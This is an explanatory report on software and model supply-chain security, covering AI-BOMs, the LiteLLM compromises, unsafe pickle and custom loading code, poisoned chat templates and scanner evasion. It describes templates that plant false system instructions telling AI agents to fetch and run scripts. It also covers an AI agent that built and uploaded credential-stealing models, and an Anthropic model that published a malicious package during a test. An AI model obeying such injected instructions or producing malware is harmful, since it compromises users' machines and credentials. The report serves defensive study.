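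It isn't clear what should count as a vulnerability in a set of weights. A planted backdoor surely should. But an attacker can fool almost any image model by making small, carefully chosen changes to a picture. If that weakness counts, nearly every image model needs an entry, and the entries won't help anyone choose between models. Ordinary mistakes are even harder to classify. If a model often misses runways in fog, its makers should document that limitation, but whether it is also a security flaw depends on where the model is used and whether an attacker could exploit the limitation.

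Version numbers don't help much either. Fine-tuning or quantising a model produces a new file with a new hash and often a new name, and the new file may still contain the old fault. In the hypothetical detector, the quantised model shares no identifier with the backbone, so a program would connect the two only if the AI-BOM listed the backbone as an ancestor. Even then, an engineer couldn't trace the fault through the weights as they would trace a function call. They would need to know the trigger, test the quantised model with it, and then determine whether an attacker could put it in front of the aircraft's camera.

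It is also unclear who would assign the number. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities issue CVE numbers, and large software companies often do so for their own products. Somebody who uploads a fine-tuned model to Hugging Face in their spare time is unlikely to have a process for this, and somebody who planted a backdoor would not want to report it. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes a separate database for flaws in AI models, with AI-BOMs to help catalogue them. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group takes a more modest approach. One of its elements is a link to a list of the system's known vulnerabilities, which can be on the provider's own page. Customers then know where to look, but the provider may decide what to list.

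A package URL (purl) can identify an exact version of a model on Hugging Face, but vulnerability databases mostly lack agreed entries for those identifiers to match.

### How complete the records are

*On the adoption of software bill of materials in open-source software projects* (Nocera, Romano and colleagues, 2025) found that few projects have adopted ordinary SBOMs, although the number is rising. Only a limited fraction of the SBOMs examined contained the minimum or recommended information, and some did not follow the rules of their format.

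AI-BOMs have further to go. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, collected records of 2,942,466 models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. For each one, they ran an OWASP program that gathers what the model's page and files contain, writes a CycloneDX AI-BOM and scores it out of 100. The program sorts the fields into five categories and computes

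score = P × Σ Wᵢ × (fields present in category i / fields in category i)

where the weights Wᵢ add up to 100 and P is a penalty for missing important fields. The model card category has the largest weight, 30.

The average score was 54.31, about half the maximum, which overstates how complete the documentation is. This is because 20 of the points come from fields the program can fill in for any model, such as the file's format and serial number. More points come from facts that every model page has, such as a name and a download address. The lowest score in the sample was 46.6, less than 8 points below the average, and the highest was 68.7.

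The figures for individual fields are more informative:

| Field | Share of AI-BOMs that include it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to source code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |

In these figures, a field may be missing because the developer wrote nothing or because the program failed to pick up what they wrote. Seven of the model card fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty in all 97,940 AI-BOMs. Hugging Face's own template for model pages has a section on uses, so very likely some developers of popular models filled it in. Several of the seven are also SPDX fields, although the program writes CycloneDX files. The program probably doesn't extract these fields.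 The very low figure for descriptions may have a similar cause.

Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the program's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. They checked 100 AI-BOMs by hand to confirm that they had copied the program's scores correctly, but didn't check whether the program had read the model pages correctly, so the program's accuracy is unknown. The differences between models are probably more reliable than the totals, because the same program read every page. For example, 64.93 per cent of models with a linked paper had a named dataset, compared with 35.35 per cent of the rest.

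Text-generation models make up 84 per cent of the sample, so the averages mostly reflect them. Datasets are much better documented for image classifiers, the kind of model the hypothetical company would use as a backbone. At least one dataset is named for 914 of the 1,082 image classifiers in the sample, or about 84 per cent, though those lists may be incomplete.

One way to avoid relying on bad documentation is to generate the AI-BOM during training, when a program can observe the inputs directly. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a training platform that records the datasets, the software environment and the hashes during the run, then signs the result. The hypothetical company could use such a platform for its own fine-tuning, but for the backbone it would have to rely on whatever the other laboratory wrote down, because the laboratory has already finished that training.

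### What governments ask for

CISA states that its minimum elements create no new requirements, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group calls its elements "not mandatory". Buyers can still use these two official lists as a guide to what they can reasonably ask for. CISA also advises organisations to settle details in contracts, such as how often the supplier must provide a new SBOM and what happens when someone finds an error in one.

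The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to draw up an SBOM and keep it with the product's technical documentation. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level dependencies, which is less than the minimum in the US list, and manufacturers don't have to publish it. The Act's SBOM clause doesn't mention training data. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duty to report actively exploited flaws starts on 11 September 2026, and most other duties, including the SBOM, start on 11 December 2027.

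Germany's Federal Office for Information Security wrote technical guideline TR-03183-2 to help manufacturers prepare for the Act. The agency goes further than the Act by asking manufacturers to trace dependencies beyond the top level, through everything they deliver.

The Act does not apply to products certified under the EU's civil aviation regulation. The hypothetical runway detector would therefore be exempt once an authority had certified it as aircraft equipment. Software the company sold without such a certificate, such as a program for airports to check their runway markings, could still come under the Act. An aircraft manufacturer could also require an SBOM for the detector by contract.

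### The case against inventories, and the reply

Critics often complain that bills of materials prove nothing about quality. An AI-BOM can be completely accurate and still list a poisoned dataset and a backdoored model. A developer might also treat it as a substitute for testing the components. *AIBoMGen* adds that an inventory can't effectively support security unless people can confirm that it is authentic and unaltered. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group concedes that an AI-BOM is not enough by itself, and wants companies to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

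Defenders of the inventory can accept all of this, because its main purpose is to find components, not to judge them. If the laboratory behind the hypothetical backbone announced a break-in, a company with AI-BOMs could search them for one identifier and soon have a list of affected products. A company without them would have to ask every team which models it had used, even for products whose developers had left. The Log4j flaw caused this kind of trouble because most affected packages used the library only indirectly. CISA claims that SBOMs significantly speed up responses to a disclosure, which is plausible, though it gives no measurements.

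How much time an inventory saves depends on how complete it is. CISA wants recipients of an SBOM to be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect them if the faulty component isn't listed. That conclusion would be unsafe for datasets, because about 61 per cent of the AI-BOMs that Erfan and colleagues generated name none. After a disclosure like the one about LAION-5B, a search of those AI-BOMs would find some of the affected models, but somebody would still have to investigate every model with no dataset listed.

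## Compromised packages and build tools

An AI-BOM can show that the hypothetical company's training program uses version 2.4.1 of an image library, but not that an attacker uploaded that version an hour ago with the maintainer's stolen password. Most packages an AI system depends on are ordinary software, and attackers compromise them in the same ways as any other software.

### How a package goes bad

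An attacker who steals a project's publishing credential can release a new version under the project's name, so users have little reason to suspect it. The credential is often a token, a long string that a registry accepts in place of a login. The best sign of tampering is usually code in the package that is missing from the project's public source.

An attacker without a credential can upload a new package with a name close to a popular one, such as "imaglib" for the hypothetical "imagelib", and wait for someone to mistype the popular name. A company can reduce this risk by having a second person check every new name in a manifest. Assured (2026) reports that attackers are moving from look-alikes to well-known packages, which reach far more users. Look-alike names work on model registries too, where the malicious upload is a model. AI models can also publish malicious packages. In July 2026,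 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had done so during a test, and that the package had run on 15 systems.

Attackers can also tamper with a build tool, as they did at SolarWinds. Any tool the pipeline runs, including compilers, test programs and security scanners, may be able to read passwords or change files. The source code stays clean, so reviewing it won't reveal the tampering. An engineer has to compare the finished package with what the source should have produced.

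A widely used library may also contain an unintentional flaw, as Log4j did. LiteLLM, the Python package for calling language models, had one in the code that checks users' access keys. According to LiteLLM, the flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, and version 1.83.7 fixed it.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets a program call models from many companies through one interface, so it often runs on machines that store access keys for all of them. Developers download it more than 95 million times a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026). In March 2026, attackers reached it through Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws.

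Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* describes how the attackers first took an access token from Trivy's release automation. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* reports Aqua's explanation that the replacement took a few days, during which an attacker with a token that still worked could have copied the new credentials.

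On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP published a tampered version of Trivy (0.69.4). It also altered nearly all the version tags of the add-on that runs Trivy inside GitHub pipelines. A tag is a label that points to one state of the code, and whoever controls the repository can usually move it. Pluto Security counts 76 of 77 tags altered, while BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) counts 75 of 76. The malicious code copied credentials from each pipeline that ran it, then let the normal scan run, so the pipeline appeared to have worked.

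TeamPCP attacked tools from another security company, Checkmarx, on 23 March, and researchers believe it also compromised packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. A researcher quoted in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* thinks the group picked security tools deliberately, because such tools tend to run where companies keep valuable credentials.

LiteLLM's pipeline was a good example. Krrish Dholakia and Ishaan Jaff, who run the company behind the package, give three causes in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026):

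- The pipeline downloaded Trivy without specifying a version.
- All the steps ran in one shared environment.
- That environment contained permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI and to the registries for container images.

The tampered scanner could therefore read the PyPI token, although scanning doesn't require one. Rankiteo's *LiteLLM and Berri AI* reports that LiteLLM's accounts had two-factor login, but anyone with the token could publish without logging in.

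### The March releases

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded one particular LiteLLM file. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the code ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

Both versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that engineers use to log in to other machines. They encrypted what they found and sent it to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own. This could matter even to a company with no language model in its product. Suppose a labelling tool at the hypothetical runway company had installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. A thief could have copied the password to the company's store of photographs and checkpoints and used it to alter those files.

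Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, reported the code after it caused serious problems on his computer. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes. Warning other users was harder because the attackers seem to have controlled the owner's GitHub account as well. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that the owner's account closed the public discussion of the problem and that hundreds of bots flooded it with messages.

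The attackers stole a credential from LiteLLM's release pipeline, but they almost certainly uploaded the malware to PyPI directly rather than through the pipeline. Some accounts instead describe a poisoned pipeline, which suggests that LiteLLM's own build produced the bad packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that initial evidence points to a direct upload that bypassed the official pipeline. The project found no malicious code in its main source code, and researchers at Endor Labs found the malware in the packages but not in the GitHub repository. PyPI's security team also concluded that the attackers uploaded the versions with a token stolen through Trivy, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum.

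Users of the official container images were not affected, because the project built those images from a list of dependencies with fixed versions, so a new release on PyPI would not be included automatically. People who stayed on an earlier version or installed from the source code on GitHub were also safe. The people at risk had installed LiteLLM without specifying a version, or had installed another package that depended on LiteLLM without specifying one.

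Forty minutes was still long enough to do a lot of damage. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. A company's presence in the archive doesn't prove that anyone later broke into its systems.

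### What the project changed

LiteLLM paused its releases, replaced its credentials and hired Google's Mandiant team to investigate. It also deleted about 6,000 old branches (parallel copies of the code) that an intruder could have misused. On 30 March, it released version 1.83.0 from a rebuilt pipeline that ran tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments.

The new pipeline used trusted publishing instead of a stored PyPI token. With trusted publishing, a project tells PyPI in advance which repository and pipeline may release its package. When that pipeline runs, GitHub issues a signed statement identifying it. PyPI checks the statement and returns a token that expires within minutes.

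According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the project also signed its container images, locked its version tags so that nobody could move them, and allowed only an account tied to one particular office laptop to publish releases.

### The October compromise

The next attack exploited a mistake made in May, when someone at the company put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform for running AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the team noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key.

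On 10 October, an attacker used that key to get into the platform. A GitHub token stored there belonged to an owner of the project's GitHub organisation and gave the attacker control of every repository, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). The attacker then ran pipelines that copied out the tokens of two engineers. (Early reports blamed tokens left in log files. LiteLLM had suspected this on the first day, but its full analysis of 23 October traced the theft to the unrevoked key.)

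On 21 October, the attacker changed LiteLLM's release pipeline to take source code from Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen. The attacker used one stolen account to start the release, another to approve it and a third to delete the logs. In LiteLLM's words, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, 1.107.0.

Like 1.82.8, that version ran whenever Python started. It was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and the container images were available for about two and a half hours. Martin reports about 49,000 downloads, and within four and a half hours of the upload the attacker was testing which AI models could be run with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

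The attacker got around most of the repairs from the spring:

| Repair after March | What happened in October |
|---|---|
| Trusted publishing | The approved pipeline did the publishing, so PyPI accepted the package |
| Signed container images | The pipeline signed the malicious images |
| Protected branches | The attacker switched the protection off with the owner's token |
| Approval from one office laptop | The team had relaxed this rule days earlier, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release |
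| Version tags that nobody can move | The attacker published a new version, and general tags such as "latest" pointed to it |

The approval rule might have stopped the attack if the team had not relaxed it. They wanted two engineers to be able to release bug fixes every day, but after the change, two stolen accounts were enough to carry out the attack.

Both compromises began with a credential that its owners knew was exposed, or at least had good reason to suspect was. Aqua replaced its credentials too slowly, and LiteLLM removed a file without revoking the key in it. Revoking that key in May would have closed the route the attacker took in October, and would have been far less work than rebuilding a pipeline.

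### Pinning versions

Pinning a dependency means naming one exact version of it, so the package manager won't install a newer one on its own. Developers can also add the file's hash, and the package manager then rejects any file that doesn't match. They have to pin transitive dependencies too, or another package can still pull in a new release.

Pinning would have protected users from both bad LiteLLM releases if they had chosen their version before those releases came out. It would probably have protected LiteLLM from the Trivy compromise as well. But pinning to a tag is weaker than pinning to a hash. Pipelines that named one of the moved Trivy tags ran malicious code even though nobody had edited their configuration. A pipeline pinned to the hash of an earlier commit would have kept running the code from that commit.

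Pinning probably kept many LiteLLM users from downloading the bad version in October. The security firm Socket puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week, which averages about 237,000 in the 104 minutes that the bad version was on PyPI. The 49,000 downloads of 1.107.0 are about a fifth of that. Most of the others were presumably requests for a particular older version. The comparison is rough because traffic varies through the day, and neither figure is a count of people because one automated pipeline can download the same package many times.

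A hash does not show that the pinned version is safe. A developer who pinned LiteLLM at noon UTC on 21 October would have recorded the hash of the malicious file, and every later check would have matched it.

Pinning an old version can also leave users exposed to flaws disclosed later. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to pin a safe version such as 1.82.6. That version was free of TeamPCP's malware, but it falls in the range affected by the access-key flaw that the project disclosed in April. Anyone who pinned it and didn't update after the disclosure remained vulnerable to that flaw.

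### Waiting before updating

Since users have to update eventually, they can at least avoid being the first to do so. Some package managers can enforce a minimum age and ignore any version published more recently. If the minimum age is d and it takes time T for somebody to discover and remove a malicious release, the delay works whenever

T < d

T was about 40 minutes in March and 104 minutes in October, so a one-day delay would have blocked both. Dholakia and Jaff planned such a delay for the packages that LiteLLM's own pipeline uses. No practical delay would have helped with SolarWinds, where the hidden code went unnoticed for most of a year.

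Waiting to install new releases also delays security fixes. Attempts to exploit the access-key flaw began about 36 hours after the advisory reached the main vulnerability feeds, according to Penligent (2026). A company that installed the fix a week after the advisory reached those feeds would have been exposed to these attempts for five and a half days. The usual answer is to let urgent security fixes skip the wait, but somebody then has to confirm that each fix is genuine, because an attacker can describe a malicious release as urgent too.

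McMahon found the March malware because he had installed it. If everyone waited a day before installing new packages, users would depend on security firms to inspect them as they appear. Several firms do this, but a company that relies on a delay should probably find out whether anyone inspects the packages it uses.

### Short-lived credentials and isolated builds

In March, LiteLLM used neither trusted publishing nor an isolated build, either of which would probably have prevented the direct upload. Trusted publishing would have left no permanent PyPI token in the pipeline for Trivy to leak. If the build had been isolated, the security scan would have run in its own environment without publishing credentials, and the tampered scanner would have found much less to steal.

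Trusted publishing and isolation both depend on outsiders being unable to rewrite the pipeline, which the attacker in October could do. Trusted publishing lets PyPI confirm which pipeline requested a token, but not whether an intruder has changed that pipeline's instructions. Isolation prevents one step from accessing another's secrets, but an intruder with an owner's token can redefine the steps. Projects that adopt these measures therefore still need to protect the few accounts that can change the pipeline, and to keep those accounts' tokens out of experimental tools.

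### Why a scanner misses a new release

A scanner that relies on a vulnerability database can block installations of a malicious version only between the time the database lists it and the time the registry removes it. If the database lists the version after the registry has removed it, the scanner blocks none.

In March, r was about 40 minutes after p. For scanners to flag the malware before r, somebody would have had to notice it, report it and get it confirmed. The database's maintainers would then have had to write an entry, and every user's scanner would have had to download it. Until then, a search for LiteLLM 1.82.8 would have found nothing wrong, as it would for any legitimate release of the same age. Scanning more often doesn't solve this, because the database has no entry to match.

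Scanners are more useful after an attack. LiteLLM published scripts that search old pipeline logs for the two bad versions, so that companies could find which machines had installed them and replace the credentials there. Scanners also suit mistakes like the access-key flaw, where the faulty versions stay in use for months. But a scanner is one more dependency, and the Trivy attack shows why it should run with as little access as possible.

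Comparing a package with its source code can reveal tampering before anyone has reported it. Mozilla.ai recommends this check, along with pinning by hash, according to a summary by Arthur (2026). It could have exposed both LiteLLM compromises, in March and October, because the malware was not in the project's official source code either time. The check takes some effort because a build can add legitimate files that aren't in the source, but a new file that runs whenever Python starts should still stand out.

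### What developers report

Online discussions give a broader picture of the security problems developers deal with from day to day than news reports, which cover the spectacular attacks. Nguyen and colleagues read 753 posts closely and identified 32 kinds of security problem and 24 kinds of solution. They grouped both under four themes: system and software, external tools and ecosystem, models, and data.

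Incompatible dependencies and unsafe deserialisation, in which a program runs code hidden in a file it opens, were among the most frequent problems. Fixes often fell under a different theme from the problems they solved, so the totals of 32 problems and 24 solutions don't mean that eight problems had no solution.

The study also suggests that keyword searches miss most discussion of security problems. About 1 per cent of the posts contained an explicit security term such as "vulnerability" or "CVE", while the trained classifier flagged 14 per cent. Developers often describe a symptom before anyone has called it a security problem.

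Attackers published versions of Ultralytics, a package for image-recognition models, that secretly mined cryptocurrency. Developers reported on GitHub that the package on PyPI did not match the source code. Users of other programs that depended on Ultralytics separately reported mining on their machines. The main discussion drew more than 150 interactions as people worked out what had happened and how to respond. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that disclosure through official vulnerability databases can take up to 392 days. A company could learn of a bad release much sooner by following public discussions of the packages it depends on most.

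## Model files that run code when loaded

Several common ways of sharing a model let its publisher run code on the machine of anyone who loads it. The code can be in the file that stores the weights, in Python files in the same repository, or in a text template stored beside the weights. Developers who know that a package contains code can easily overlook this risk because they think of a model file as data.

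### Pickle files

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to disk. A pickle file holds a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, such as "make a list" or "put this number in it". One kind of instruction names a function and calls it. Python needs this for complicated objects that only their own functions can rebuild, but it doesn't restrict which functions a file may name. An attacker can therefore write a pickle that calls a function for running operating-system commands.

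The call runs while Python loads the file, with all the permissions of the person loading it. The file can still produce a working model, so the developer may notice nothing. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) explains that PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, normally saves checkpoints as compressed archives with a pickle inside.

Since version 2.6, PyTorch has loaded checkpoints with the `weights_only` setting turned on by default. It permits only the few functions needed to rebuild arrays of numbers and other simple objects, and rejects a file that refers to anything else. A developer can still turn the setting off, and may be tempted to if an old checkpoint won't load. The setting doesn't protect programs that open pickles with Python's own loader.

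### What safetensors guarantees

The Safetensors format stores only numbers and metadata. Each file begins with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each array of weights, and the numbers follow. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the loader only has to copy numbers into memory. It also forbids extra data at the end of the file, according to 黃's article *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* in the Hong Kong outlet HK01. An attacker therefore can't append a program to a valid file.

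These guarantees cover only the safetensors file, not any Python code or template in the same repository. The format does not guarantee that the weights are safe to use, since the file can hold a backdoored model. It also does not prove that the weights came from the laboratory named on the page, which requires a signature.

Suppose the hypothetical runway company wants a backbone published only as a pickle. The company could load it once, with `weights_only` enabled, on a machine with no network connection or credentials, save the weights as safetensors, and then wipe the machine. Its engineers would use only the new file. Converting the backbone on an ordinary laptop would be much riskier, because conversion involves opening the pickle.

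### Loading code supplied with a model

A checkpoint contains the weights w but not the function f that uses them. For common designs, f is already in a library such as Hugging Face's transformers. The model's repository includes a configuration file that names the design, and the library supplies the code. When researchers invent a new kind of layer, no library contains it yet, so they put their own Python files in the repository and point to them in the configuration file.

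The transformers library downloads and runs a model's own Python files only if the developer sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The code runs with the developer's full permissions, usually before the library reads any weights. Leaving the setting off removes this risk but rules out models that need their own code. A developer who needs such a model can read its Python files first and pin the revision they read, because the owner can change the files at any time.

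Datasets can also come with code that runs when they are loaded. The attackers who broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 used such code, among other methods, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*.

### Templates and GGUF files

A language model takes in one long piece of text, so a program first has to turn a conversation into that form, with markers to show who is speaking. It uses a chat template, usually written in a small programming language called Jinja. The template runs every time somebody sends the model a message. Image models like the hypothetical runway detector don't need one.

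If a program runs Jinja without restrictions, a malicious template can reach ordinary Python functions and execute commands. The transformers library blocks this by running templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment that cuts them off from the rest of the machine. Some servers run templates in plain Jinja, without a sandbox.

The template can also slip instructions into the text the model receives. A sandbox can't prevent this, because templates are meant to add text. The remedy is to replace the supplied template with a reviewed one. Developers should also avoid letting a model run commands on an important machine.

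Templates often arrive inside GGUF files. GGUF is a format for running language models on personal computers that stores the weights, the template and other settings in one file. Pillar Security attributes the format's popularity partly to this convenience and partly to quantisation, which can make models 50 to 75 per cent smaller. Opening a GGUF file isn't supposed to run any code outside the template, but Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* notes that most users can see little of the instructions their models receive.

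In June 2025, Pillar Security reported poisoned templates to Hugging Face and to the developer of LM Studio, a program for running models locally. According to TechIntelPro, neither classed them as a direct vulnerability, and they left users to vet the models themselves. Their position has some merit, because a template that adds text is working as designed, but few users open a template before chatting with a model. Attackers were using the method by November 2026.

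### How many models need their own code

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, counted the repositories with custom loading code on five model hubs:

| Hub | Share with custom loading code | Number with it | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
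| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

The total is about 46,000 repositories, though some models probably appear more than once because OpenCSG copies repositories from other sites. OpenMMLab's figure is 100 per cent partly because the researchers included everything on it, since it has its own loading library. The two small hubs still matter to the hypothetical company because they specialise in tasks such as object detection.

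Outside OpenMMLab, the study counted a repository if it had a "custom code" tag or contained a file with one of several telltale names. Some repositories may have such a file without needing it, so the shares could be a little high. The shares also exclude models that are risky only because they use pickle.

The share of repositories with such code is also a poor guide to how often people run it, because a few models account for a large part of all downloads. Siddiq and colleagues explain the setting using DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models. New repositories with custom code on Hugging Face rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025.

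Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 online discussions among developers about these settings. Some developers thought that `trust_remote_code` only gave permission to load a model's metadata. Others confused it with pinning a revision. Both groups could have run a stranger's code without realising it.

As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs with documented automatic scanning of uploads, while OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed every contribution. None of the hubs isolated custom code while a model was loading.

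### The false OpenAI repository

On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers had copied OpenAI's model page almost word for word and added an instruction to download the repository and run either `start.bat` or `loader.py`.

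The Python file printed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public website. On Windows, that command led to a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers could change the command without touching the repository, so a developer who had pinned the repository's revision would still have received the current one.

A safer file format or loading setting would not have helped much here, because the victims ran the program themselves. Preventing this kind of attack takes a different precaution, such as checking that the repository belongs to OpenAI's own account.

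The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes that somebody inflated both figures to make the repository look trustworthy, and The Hacker News (2026) reports the same suspicion. The evidence is strongest for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts behind them had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. Nobody has published a comparable breakdown of the downloads, so the number of real ones is unknown. Even a real download infected a computer only if someone ran the file on Windows. In *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, Fadilpašić treats the download count as the number of infected computers, which is almost certainly wrong.

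Hugging Face had removed the repository by the morning of 8 May. HiddenLayer also found that another account had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same loader on 24 April.

### Models published by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026, the security company JFrog reported a set of malicious models that it believed an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the report. The agent was ARTEX, a tool for attacking computer systems, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog couldn't identify the person directing it.

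The first model posed as a fine-tuned version of Llama, a well-known language model, and used all three of the routes described above:

- Its configuration file pointed to malicious Python files, which ran if the user had set `trust_remote_code=True`.
- Two pickle files contained the same malicious code. PyTorch 2.6 or later would have refused to run it under the default setting.
- Its chat template tried to escape from Jinja and run commands. The sandbox in transformers would have stopped it, but a server using plain Jinja would not.

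A user with a current version of PyTorch, transformers' own template handling and `trust_remote_code` off was therefore safe from all three.

The code collected passwords and access keys from the machine and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A company that lets its servers download from Hugging Face might not notice this traffic, so ThreatRoundup recommends allowing downloads but blocking uploads. The first victim was the agent that carried out the attack. Fourteen seconds after the agent uploaded the code, it ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's API key and database password.

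Five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights. It relied on custom loading code, so a pickle scanner had nothing to find, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no stolen data from real victims, so the download counts matter little here.

### Five GGUF models out of 3.27 million repositories

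Two days later, a project called Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads.

Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k and made up 1,946 of the downloads. Each GGUF file had a Windows remote-control program attached after the weights. Software that runs GGUF models never reads that far, so the program did nothing by itself. The chat templates were harmless at first. On 26 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), the attacker replaced them with versions that made the model begin every answer with a line of commands. Pasting that line into PowerShell, the Windows command program, would extract and start the hidden program.

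The other three models came from an account called timdedid and targeted AI agents. If the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction to download a script and run it. This could work only if the user had given the agent permission to run commands. Malspark couldn't recover the script, so it is unclear what it would have done.

People who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received the hidden program but not the template that would extract it, so the 2,428 downloads do not represent 2,428 victims, despite the title of Düzgün's report. Nobody appears to have accused the attackers of inflating these counts, but repeat downloads could make them higher than the number of people.

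Accounts of the removal differ by a day or two:

- All five models were still online on 27 November, according to ThreatRoundup.
- Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled them.
- KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) queried the site on 29 November and found all five disabled.
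- 黃 dates the complete removal to 29 November, by which time the downloads had reached 2,807.

So Hugging Face disabled the models between 27 and 29 November. The count of 2,428 was current when Malspark published its findings and is not the final total. KIberblick found a copy of one of the timdedid models, with the same SHA-256 hash, still available from Ollama, another model registry, which listed 173 downloads of it.

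### How scanners work

The simplest scanners for model files use a list of forbidden functions. Picklescan, which Hugging Face uses, reads the instructions in a pickle without running them and checks whether they call any function on the list. ReversingLabs points out that such a list is hard to keep complete, and that researchers at Checkmarx had found functions that could run code but weren't on it. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting instead lists the functions it permits, so it blocks any others, including dangerous ones that nobody has thought of.

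In February 2025, ReversingLabs described two malicious models that had got past Picklescan. The attackers had broken the pickle just after the malicious instructions. Python runs a pickle's instructions in order, so it ran the malicious ones before it reached the break. Picklescan reported an error at the break but not the dangerous functions before it. heise online's *Hugging Face* notes that two other scanners had found no problem with one of the files. Help Net Security reports that screenshots suggest the models had been on Hugging Face for more than eight months. Hugging Face then removed them and improved the scanner.

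Static analysis checks code for suspicious patterns without running it. Siddiq and colleagues used it on the custom loading code from the five hubs they studied. They found that 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files could run while a model was loading, and ran several analysers on those files.

Most of the results had little to do with malware. Bandit, which checks Python code for risky patterns, flagged 2,824 of the 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, but 78 per cent of its findings were about `assert`, a common statement that checks whether a condition is true. YARA, which looks for traces of known malware, matched 2,562 repositories, but 83 per cent of those matches came from a rule that recognises a 3D drawing format. The study doesn't treat either set as confirmed malware. A company that rejected every flagged repository would therefore lose many models without good reason.

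Semgrep, another analyser, gave more relevant results. It flagged 1,691 of the Hugging Face repositories, and about two-thirds of the weaknesses it classified involved unsafe deserialisation, mostly with pickle. Even if a developer chose a model because its weights are in safetensors, the model's loading code could still open a pickle file.

The researchers also ran four scanners designed for model files, including Picklescan, on the same repositories. The scanners found nothing in the code that runs during loading, because they mainly examine stored weights. A clean result from a pickle scanner is no evidence that a repository's Python files are safe.

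A third method is to load the model on an isolated machine and watch what it does. This can catch a file that unexpectedly opens a network connection or reads passwords, even if its code is unfamiliar. But it catches only what happens during the test. The program behind the false OpenAI repository checked whether it was on a test machine, and a test on Linux would not have reached it. Loading the Mir2k models would have shown nothing, because the attack began only when a person pasted the command.

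According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert about the Mir2k files, but scanners can catch files like these once someone knows where to look. Malspark's free tool checks the template and looks for extra data after the weights, without running anything. It can also rebuild the file without the extra data, leaving the weights unchanged.

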